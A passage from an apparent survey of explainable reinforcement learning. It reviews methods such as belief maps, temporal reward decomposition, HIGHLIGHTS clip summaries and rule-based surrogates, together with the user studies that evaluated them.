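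In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made the states visible by training MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the game. Across two board games and three Atari games, the decoder made no consistent difference to how well MuZero played. When they decoded part of a search tree from Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, legal positions came out clearly. The tree also contained impossible positions, where a stone was placed on an occupied point or play continued after Black had won, and these came out blurred.

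The Tug of War agent had also searched past the end of the game, which distorted its choice. MuZero's value estimates, by contrast, stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a Gomoku game, so the impossible positions had little effect on its play.

MuZero's predictions generally got worse the further ahead it looked, especially in the Atari games, where small moving objects blurred or vanished. Guei and colleagues say it still played well because Monte Carlo tree search averages many estimates, so some of the errors cancel out. But averaging has limits, and very large searches made the agent play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

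The decoded pictures are limited evidence about MuZero's latent states. A blurred board might mean that the latent state doesn't encode a clear position, but the decoder was trained only on positions from real games and might blur an impossible position even if the latent state encodes it clearly. The pictures also come from a version of MuZero trained with a decoder from the start, and an ordinary MuZero may organise its states differently.

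Even if the picture were clear, the agent's prediction could be wrong. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three agents with learned world models on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They compared the latent state each model predicted with the one it computed from what actually happened. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after a few steps. The paper concludes that none of the three solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully.

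They also removed the reward-trained parts of one agent, TD-MPC2, and planned with its predicted dynamics alone. Agents that had learned from images then did much worse on two of the three tasks, which means the removed parts had been making up for a poor world model. Versions with accurate predictions did as well as before. If an agent's model is poor, showing people its predicted future could mislead them about what will happen and why the agent succeeds.

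### When the planner returns a policy

Fights in Tug of War are partly random, but the transition model predicts a single outcome for each pair of purchases, which keeps the tree small. With three possible outcomes per pair, the tree would grow from 3,000 leaves to 27,000, and the agent would need a response for each outcome. Planners for uncertain environments therefore often return a policy instead of a plan, and a large policy is hard for people to read even when a planner produced it.

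Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, try to explain such policies by focusing on the decisions that matter. In their example, a robot crosses a map of 25 cells, and each move works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. At one cell, moving east leaves an expected 5.7 cells to travel and moving south leaves 9.7. Because the choice changes the expected distance, their program marks the cell as *critical*. It explains the robot's moves only at critical cells, with reasons such as that a move leads to the shortest route or leaves the most choices open later.

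Chen and colleagues tested this online with 100 people, who saw routes on three larger maps and rated several kinds of explanation. Giving a reason for a move raised people's ratings of their own understanding. The reason about the shortest route also raised their trust, but the one about keeping choices open hardly did. Leaving out the less important cells saved time but lowered ratings of both understanding and trust, and 58% of people preferred the full list of moves, while 26% preferred the shortened one. The complete method, which gives reasons only at critical cells, took less time than the full list but did not improve understanding, although they had predicted it would. Their general conclusion that contrastive explanations increase understanding fits the results for single reasons better than those for the complete method.

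The participants rated how well they understood the explanations but never had to predict what the robot would do. Each explanation of a whole journey followed a single route. One route is enough in the 25-cell example because a failed move delays the robot without taking it off its route, so the policy amounts to a plan. If the robot could skid into a neighbouring cell, people would also need to know what it would do from there.

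## Agents trained to report what they expect

Many reactive agents choose their actions by Q-value, which is a prediction about the future compressed into one number. Unpacking that number into the states and rewards behind it would let people see what the agent expects, much as they can with a planner. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that this is impossible in general after training, and proposed that agents record the future they expect as they learn.

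### Two routes worth 2

Their proof uses a small example. An agent starts at a fork and moves to an upper or a lower junction, earning nothing for the move. At each junction, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, and rewards are not discounted. Either route can therefore earn a total of 2. Someone who learns only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to follow.

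If a corridor led to the fork, the Q-value of walking down the corridor would also be 2, whichever way the agent later turned. The grid robot's 0.48 is ambiguous in the same way.

The theorem applies only to environments with more than one optimal policy. If the best reward on the lower route were 1.9, a fully trained agent would take the upper route, and a reader with a map and all the Q-values could trace that route by following the largest one at each junction. A single Q-value would still be ambiguous, since a total of 2 could be one reward of 2 or two rewards of 1.

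The proof also assumes that the reader has only the values. A reader who has the policy and a simulator can run the agent and see which way it turns at the fork.

### Running the policy forward

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, built explanations from such simulations. In their example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A person asks why it moves up and then right, instead of going right to the wall and then up. The program turns the person's suggestion into a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions:

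$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Here Q_t is the agent's own values, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f is the values the second policy uses. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the second policy follows the suggestion at first and then goes back to what the agent would normally do. The program runs both policies through a transition model. Classifiers translate the resulting states into phrases such as "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the consequences that differ between the two policies.

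In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of ready-made explanations and picked the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining a single action may have seemed trivial. Participants in a later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), also often preferred a complete explanation of a policy to a contrastive one, and the complete explanations never did worse, at least when they were of reasonable length.

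The simulation normally follows the single most likely path, which can be a poor guide when much depends on chance. When the grid robot's wheels slipped on one move in ten, its most likely path had only a 43% chance of occurring. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, add a best case and a worst case. They proved that finding these exactly is at least as hard as finding a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, a problem known to be difficult. They therefore approximate the two cases by training two versions of the environment as if each were an agent, one helpful and one hostile, and running the policy in each.

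A good simulator shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Suppose an agent avoids a door because it greatly overestimates the danger behind it. Every rollout will show the agent avoiding the door, but not the mistaken estimate that causes it to do so.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to learn a second table alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, this *belief map*, written **H**, holds the number of times the agent expects to visit every other state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The two tables learn from the same experience at the same moment:

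$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s_{\text{next}},a^{*})\right]$$

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{\text{next}},a^{*})\right]$$

The first line is ordinary Q-learning. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate, and a* is the action with the largest Q-value in the next state. The second line replaces the reward r with a map that has a 1 at the current state and action and zeros everywhere else, so the belief map adds up visits instead of rewards.

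For the grid robot's first move to the right, the finished map has a 1 for that move, 0.9 for the next move along the bottom row, 0.81 for the one after, and so on down to 0.48 for the move into the goal. The map for starting with "up" shows a route along the second row instead, even though the two first moves have the same Q-value.

The maps also add up to the right Q-values. Multiply each expected visit by the reward for that state and action, add the results, and the total is the Q-value:

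$$\sum_{s',a'}\mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a')=Q(s,a)$$

The proof is by induction. If both tables start at zero, the equation holds because both sides are zero. Suppose it holds before some update. Both tables move the same fraction α from their old values towards a new target. Multiplying the map's target by the rewards turns the 1 into the reward r and the next state's map into the next state's Q-value. This gives the Q-learning target, so the equation still holds after the update. It therefore holds throughout training, even while the Q-values are wrong.

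The equation is a weak test by itself. In the grid, only moves into the goal earn anything, so a map could have nonsense in all its other entries and still give the right total. The better reason to trust a belief map is that the same experiences, in the same order, produced both the map and the agent's values. But the map only records what went into those values, and the agent never uses it to choose actions.

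An example from blackjack shows why such a record is useful. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Both held cards worth 7 against a dealer's 5. The poorly trained agent's map overestimated its chance of eventually going bust if it took another card. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the agent expected to go bust on a later card. The overestimate made it stop drawing too early. The evidence is a visual comparison of two agents, and nobody tested whether the maps help developers find such faults.

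In another task, an agent balances a pole on a cart but sees positions and speeds only in coarse steps. Every rollout from the same start is identical, while the belief map spreads over many possible states. The rollout is the better forecast here, but the map better shows how little the agent can distinguish. In a third task, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The maps for its best and second-best actions show two different routes of equal value, so the ambiguity in the proof also occurs in a standard test problem.

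Belief maps grow quickly with the size of the problem. The plain grid has 25 cells and four moves, which makes 100 pairs of state and action. Each pair needs a map with 100 entries, so the maps hold 10,000 numbers. With the ten doors, there are 102,400 pairs and the maps need about ten billion numbers. Larger problems need a neural network to approximate the maps, but the proof then fails at its first step because networks start with random weights instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues found that the approximate maps still looked informative, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to "correct" sound behaviour.

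### When each reward is due

Belief maps also combine the probability of a visit and its timing into one number. An entry of 0.48 could mean that a visit is certain to happen seven moves from now or that it has a 53% chance of happening on the next move. Two later methods keep the time steps separate.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount rate of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. These numbers look much alike, but the futures behind them do not. In the method that Towers and colleagues call *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, the network outputs a list of expected rewards, one for each coming step:

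- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The agent can now explain its choice. Both routes earn 4 points in total, but the coins arrive sooner, and discounting gives early rewards more weight.

In a longer task, the list covers the next N steps and ends with one number for everything later. The list adds up to the ordinary Q-value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. To train the network, the method compares the first number with the reward received. It compares each later number with the discounted number one place earlier in the next state's list, since a reward five steps away now should be four steps away after one move. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the total alone, but it did not learn the correct list, which is unsurprising because many lists have the same total.

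They retrained existing Atari agents to produce these lists, which slowed training by about 10%. In one set of runs, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. The agents received at most 1 point per step during training, so in games with no negative rewards, each number in a list is also the agent's estimated chance of scoring at that step. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected to hit an alien every eight or nine steps. It was confident about the hits 6 and 15 steps away but much less certain about the timing of the next two.

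The lists can also help answer contrastive questions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues subtracted the forecast for firing from the forecast for waiting. The difference had one positive and one negative spike, then settled near zero. According to the forecasts, waiting would delay the same reward slightly and have no lasting effect.

A retrained agent chooses actions using the total of the rewards it forecasts. Because the forecasts help produce the agent's behaviour, they explain it more directly than a belief map does. But if developers keep the original agent and use the retrained one only to explain it, the forecasts describe the retrained agent's behaviour, not the original's. The forecasts also show only rewards, not events, so a reader has to know how Breakout awards points to recognise that a spike means a broken brick.

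### The chance of each event

*Temporal Policy Decomposition*, from Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, can forecast events as well as rewards. Its basic quantity is the *expected future outcome*:

$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[o_{t+h}\mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\right]$$

The number o measures whatever the user cares about at a given step. If o is 1 when a taxi refuels and 0 otherwise, this formula gives the probability that the taxi will refuel h steps after taking action a in state s and then following its policy π. If o is the reward, the discounted outcomes add up to the Q-value.

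A forecast has to stop somewhere. For outcomes between −1 and 1, cutting it off after H steps leaves out at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount rate of 0.9 and 50 steps, rewards after the last step can make up at most about 0.05 of a largest possible total of 10. This limit rises steeply with the discount rate. Towers and colleagues' Atari agents used a rate of 0.99 and 40 steps, so the limit is 67 out of a possible 100. Their lists include the remainder as a final number, so the total is still right, but most of an agent's expected reward could be in that number, which doesn't show when the reward will come.

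Ruggeri and colleagues' program learns to forecast the total outcome over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next to get the outcome of each step. It doesn't need a simulator, and it can also learn about actions the policy would not choose, which is needed to answer "Why this action and not that one?" The answer is the step-by-step difference between the forecasts for the two actions.

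The method was tested on a version of the taxi problem with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails. With 10 units left, the agent forecast that the taxi would pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after about ten. With 9 units, it forecast that the taxi would refuel first and start the pick-up around step 18. The forecasts therefore revealed a learned threshold that was not visible in the policy itself. Even with 10 units, they showed some chance of refuelling, because early traffic would send the taxi to the petrol station. A simulation of only the most likely path would have left this out.

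In another state, the policy chose to drive south instead of east. Driving south led to a quick pick-up and drop-off, but with about a one in two chance of running out of fuel at the sixth step. Driving east led to the petrol station first, but with a comparable risk of running out on the way, one step earlier. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to adjust the rewards, for example by raising the penalty for an empty tank.

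The researchers checked the forecasts against exact calculations. The average squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But some individual errors were much larger. For actions the policy chose, the worst error in a probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event. For actions it did not choose, the worst error reached 0.44 for a drop-off and 0.78 for an ordinary move. Contrastive explanations depend on forecasts for these rejected actions, so a few explanations could be badly wrong even though most are accurate.

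The forecasts also treat each step separately, so they don't show whether a 50% chance of refuelling at step 4 and a 50% chance of a pick-up at step 5 belong to the same future or to two different ones. The program also learns the policy's actual outcomes separately from the agent's Q-values. A good forecast for the poorly trained blackjack player would therefore show its true risk of going bust, but not the overestimate that made it cautious.

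### Whether people can use the forecasts

Ruggeri and colleagues did not test their forecasts on people, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a position with an explanation of one agent's decision and asked which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

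One explanation was a bar chart of the agent's next 40 expected rewards, with a summary written by the language model GPT-4o. The others were a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, a sentence giving its next action, and a saliency map. Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. Towers (2025) reports these ratings in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a fuller account of the study.

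| Explanation | Correct answers | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecasts came second in accuracy, mostly because of one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign, and they did so about half the time. They were right about the other three goals about 30% of the time, even though the forecasts contained the information needed to do better. The forecasts showed a reward every two or three steps for the dot-eater, a smaller reward at every step for the survivor, and a reward every 20 to 30 steps for the ghost-hunter. Towers suggests that people without technical training could not connect these patterns with the goals. Sixty-one of the participants had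 no experience with AI, so developers might do better.

The forecasts also had the lowest ratings for confidence and ease of use. According to the thesis's abstract, people preferred the explanations about the future, but in this study that was true only of the videos. One participant thought the forecasts were a better way to see into the agent's "mind", while others found the chart hard to interpret.

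People were poor judges of their own answers. After they read the next action, their very confident answers were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence was a better guide with the videos, where very confident answers were right 60% of the time. Ratings of understanding had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped.

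### Recovering a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent new goals and watch its choices can recover a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to Brooks's view that an agent can do without a model. Their theorem might seem to contradict Yau and colleagues' earlier proof.

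The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes them fully, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of what follows each action never change. It also assumes that the agent takes a goal as part of its input and doesn't choose actions at random. Goals can have many stages, such as reaching one cell, then another, then making a particular move. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

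The method works by asking the agent to bet. Suppose we want to know how often the grid robot's wheels grip when it tries to move right from the start. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- move up first, then try the move from the start 100 times and succeed at most k times;
- move right first, then try the move from the start 100 times and succeed more than k times.

The robot's first move shows which result it treats as more likely. If the wheels grip nine times in ten, an ideal robot bets on "more than k" when k is 89 and on "at most k" when k is 90. The value of k where the bet switches gives an estimate of 90 successes in 100, or 0.9. Repeating this for every cell and move produces a full world model.

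The error in each estimated probability P̂, compared with the true probability P, is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with 100 attempts has 201 stages, one for the first move and two for each attempt. If P is 0.9 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.03. Agents that handle longer goals must therefore encode more accurate models. The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices about the next state place no limits on what these probabilities could be.

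They tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee for these agents. The average error still fell at about the rate the formula would suggest as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. It also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

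The theorem is compatible with Yau and colleagues' proof because the two start from different information. In the proof, a reader has the values an agent learned for one set of rewards, whereas in the theorem, an experimenter can give the agent many different goals. The original table robot could not be tested this way, because it has only one goal and no way to receive another.

The two results also concern different things. A world model predicts the likely result of each action, but not which actions the agent will take. Combining it with the policy produces rollouts like those of van der Waa and colleagues, with the same limits. At Yau and colleagues' fork, the recovered model would show where both paths lead, but not which path the agent's learned value of 2 was based on.

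The method also does not recover an agent's mistakes. It approximates the true environment, and can do so only because the agent is competent. The blackjack player that overestimated its risk of going bust might not be competent enough. Richens and colleagues note that the same method would recover an agent's own model, including its errors, if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model, but this assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

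They also make clear that an agent does not necessarily plan with a model encoded in its policy. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at the network's internal activations, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban-playing agent.

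## Showing people selected moments of behaviour

Watching an agent is the simplest way to learn how it behaves, and it works whether or not the agent plans. But most of what an agent does is uneventful. Someone who watches a self-driving car sit in traffic for an hour may give up before another car cuts in front of it. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced a program that runs an agent many times and keeps about five short clips, which are meant to give viewers a picture of the whole policy.

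### Choosing the moments

HIGHLIGHTS looks for moments when the agent's choice matters. A driver who takes a later turning in a city may arrive at much the same time, but one who misses a motorway exit may be very late. The program measures the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values there:

$$I(s)=\max_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose the grid robot's floor has an open stairwell in the centre cell, and falling in ends the journey with a reward of −1. With a discount rate of 0.9, a well-trained robot has these Q-values in three of the cells:

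| Cell | Up | Right | Down | Left | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Left of the stairwell | 0.66 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.66 |
| Above the stairwell | 0.81 | 0.81 | −1 | 0.66 | 1.81 |

The worst move at the start wastes one turn, while the worst move in either of the other cells is a fall.

Suppose the summary has room for two clips and the robot visits the cells in the order shown. The first two cells fill the summary. When the robot reaches the third, the basic algorithm drops the least important clip, which shows the start, so the viewer sees two clips of the same stairwell. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the third cell only with the most similar one in the summary, the cell to the left of the stairwell. The third cell is more important, so it replaces that one, and the viewer sees one clip of the start and one of the stairwell.

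A single frame would make little sense, so Amir and Amir's experiments used clips of 40 steps, with ten steps after the chosen state and most of the rest before it. The program picked five clips from 50 simulated games. After choosing a state, it skipped the next 50 states, which kept the clips from overlapping.

### Telling a good agent from a bad one

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better agent.

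In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made of HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play, which are roughly what people see if they watch until they run out of time. Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

The opening clips were especially misleading when the best agent was paired with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the best agent's early play as risky. Clips of selected moments had a significant advantage over random clips only when the 400-game agent was compared with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst were so different that random clips were enough.

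In a second experiment, with 48 people, both versions of HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips. The rule against near-duplicates helped significantly only with the two weaker agents, where it roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct choice. Participants often mentioned that the more varied summary included a clip of a ghost catching the weakest agent.

These experiments show that clips can help people rank agents. Amir and Amir left for later work the question of whether people can tell what an agent will do next.

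### What happened and why

Clips, like any rollout, don't show why the agent acted as it did. People who only have to choose between agents, or decide when to take over from one, may not need the reason. The reason can also be added to the clip.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tried the second approach in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* by laying saliency maps over the clips. Saliency maps don't show what an action leads to, but clips partly can, so the two might complement each other. They trained three neural networks to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. The first earned the normal score, the second earned rewards only for power pills, and the third earned the normal score but lost points when a ghost caught it.

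The researchers divided 133 people among four kinds of summary, made from either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. For each agent, participants described its strategy and selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents. The researchers scored the object choices and the descriptions against answers they had written beforehand.

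| Summary | Better agent chosen | Object score | Satisfaction with the strategy task (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly raised the object scores with and without maps, and it helped people choose the better agent when there were no maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to any of these results. The maps may have improved people's written descriptions of strategy, mainly by helping them notice that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man, but this improvement was not significant either.

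Fewer than a third of the participants' justifications mentioned the maps, and the maps were easy to misread. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good if its attention was spread widely, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. The maps also didn't distinguish between the agent's possible actions, so they could not show why it went left instead of right.

Sentences are easier to read than heat maps. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turn an agent's observations and actions into text, give a language model the record of 50 runs, and ask it to summarise the policy. One of their agents had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a three-by-three area. According to the summary, the agent moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, keeping to the wall on its right.

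Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points. The three students who assessed one agent all rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls.

In a later study, one participant felt that the text explained why an agent turned at unexpected corners, and another believed it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". But the language model that wrote the text had no access to the agent's network. It had only a record of the agent's observations, its actions and the rewards it received, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour, like those of a person watching the clips. Such a summary can describe the behaviour correctly without being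 faithful to how the network chose the actions.

### When the Q-values are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own estimate of which moments matter. Suppose the grid robot has never fallen into the stairwell and treats it as ordinary floor. In the cell to the left of the stairwell, moving right would have a Q-value of 0.66 instead of −1, and the cell's importance would drop from 1.66 to about 0.12. The summary could then easily leave out the place a safety inspector most needs to see. Amir and Amir recognise that poorly trained agents may miss important states and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

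Huber and colleagues found a related problem. The Atari game allows nine actions, and two of their three agents clearly avoided some of them. An agent that has rarely tried an action may give it an arbitrarily low Q-value, which makes the gap between the best and worst Q-values meaningless. The researchers therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best actions, but this changes which states count as important. The cell above the stairwell would score zero because moving up and moving right are equally good there, even though moving down leads to a fall.

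*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose the clips themselves, so it needs no Q-values. Viewers use menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For a car on a simulated motorway, a viewer might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program translates the request into *temporal logic*, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It then searches a library of recorded runs for stretches that satisfy the resulting formula. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

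Forty people with no training in logic tried to match queries to clips and to written descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing the positions of the cars or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

Amitai and colleagues then gave 13 graduate students a faulty agent to debug. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Everyone first saw two clips of the fault and suggested what might trigger it, then used their assigned system to check their suggestions.

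| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

The students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV started ahead but fell behind, and three of them abandoned the right answer for a vaguer one. They could not call up the clips they needed to test their ideas. One complained that "watching the same behavior again and again" would not help. The students with ASQ-IT could look for clips that might prove them wrong, and four of the six who changed their minds improved their answers.

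With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. The task also suited ASQ-IT because ASQ-IT's menus included both parts of the trigger, the lane and the other car's position. A fault that depended on speed would have been harder to find because the menus did not include speed, which participants in the first study had asked for.

### Goals the agent does not have

Viewers may also think the agent is pursuing a goal that it isn't. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, videos were the best of four explanations for identifying an agent's goal, but only 11 of the 100 participants identified all four goals from them. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 41 answers were right and 46 named energy pills and ghosts. When the agent had learned to lose a life as fast as possible, 45 answers were right, but 28 named pills and ghosts and 21 named survival.

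People who saw only an agent's next action tended to assume its goal was sensible. They chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Saliency maps were even worse, since the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. A developer whose reward accidentally taught an agent to lose might therefore miss the problem when watching it.

Better-chosen clips reduce this risk. Participants in Huber and colleagues' study identified the agents' goals more often with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with random clips. Viewers who can search for clips can also test their guesses about an agent's goal. One student using ASQ-IT first thought that the faulty car was trying to catch up with faster cars. After nine queries and 72 clips, the student had dropped this idea and found exactly what triggered the car's behaviour.

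### Liking an explanation and predicting the agent

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation satisfied them, which is easier than testing what they learned. In Huber and colleagues' strategy task, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved both satisfaction and object scores, but in other studies people's satisfaction did not match what they learned.

Admoni and colleagues had 192 people watch a two-minute video of an agent and then rate two summaries of it, one written by the language model and one made of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The text got higher ratings on every measure, and 75.5% of people thought it was better for understanding the agent. Each person then saw one kind of summary and chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. People did better than guessing with both kinds, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. But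 for the agent with limited sight, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in Amir and Amir's first experiment. When people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent, they chose the better one more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

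*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* asked 51 people to predict an agent's next action, which none of the studies above did. Participants saw the agent's position in a maze and a decision tree that described its policy. A complete tree gave the agent's action directly, while a contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from that of another player, Alice, whose simple rule participants had memorised.

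The researchers tested four combinations of sizes for the two trees. People rated complete trees as easier when those trees were small. They also answered faster with complete trees when both trees were large or when the contrastive tree was the larger one. Across the four combinations, their accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% with complete trees and from 72% to 92% with contrastive ones, with no significant differences. Each person made only one prediction with each kind of tree in each combination, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also had the rules in front of them, so the study tested how well they could read a policy rather than remember one from clips.

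People can be satisfied by something that sounds like an explanation but gives no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared these *placebic* explanations with useful ones and found no significant difference in satisfaction. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), an agent explained Social Security choices to people who knew little about them. Their satisfaction correlated only weakly with their test results, and the tests identified the useful explanations better than the ratings did. Both agents gave advice, and *Beyond Satisfaction* suggests that its results may apply most strongly to agents that teach. Still, these findings add to the doubts about studies that measure only preference, such as the pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues.

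## Rewriting a policy as rules or a graph

Someone who watches clips of an agent still has to work out the rules behind its behaviour. A program can attempt this by building a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people can read instead. The program needs only a record of the agent's states and actions, so it works even on a network that nobody can inspect.

Hayes and Shah (2017) applied this idea to robots in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. Their robots recorded their own controllers running and used the records to answer questions such as "When do you do this?" A person supplied the vocabulary for the answers as a list of *predicates*, statements that are either true or false of any state.

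### From raw states to a sentence

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues quote one such answer, that a robot moves north when it has a part and is south of a delivery area. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the method could reach that answer.

Suppose the robot's log records it at position (2.1, 0.8), with a gripper force of 6 newtons and its battery at 71%, and then moving north. The designer has written three predicates. P ("has the part") is true if the gripper force is above 1 newton, S ("is south of the delivery area") if the second coordinate is below 4, and B if the battery is above half. All three are true of this entry. Thousands of entries reduce in the same way to eight combinations of true and false, which the table groups by the robot's usual action.

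| Has the part (P) | South of the delivery area (S) | Battery above half (B) | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Move north |
| Yes | Yes | No | Move north |
| Yes | No | Either | Release the part |
| No | Either | Either | Move east |

If someone asks "When do you move north?", the program joins the first two rows into one logical formula and shortens it:

$$(P\land S\land B)\lor(P\land S\land\lnot B)\;=\;P\land S$$

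The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm shortens the formula by merging combinations that differ in a single predicate until no more can be merged, then keeping the fewest that cover every case. Here it removes the battery predicate, B, because the robot moves north whether B is true or false. A sentence template turns P ∧ S into "I move north when I have the part and am south of the delivery area."

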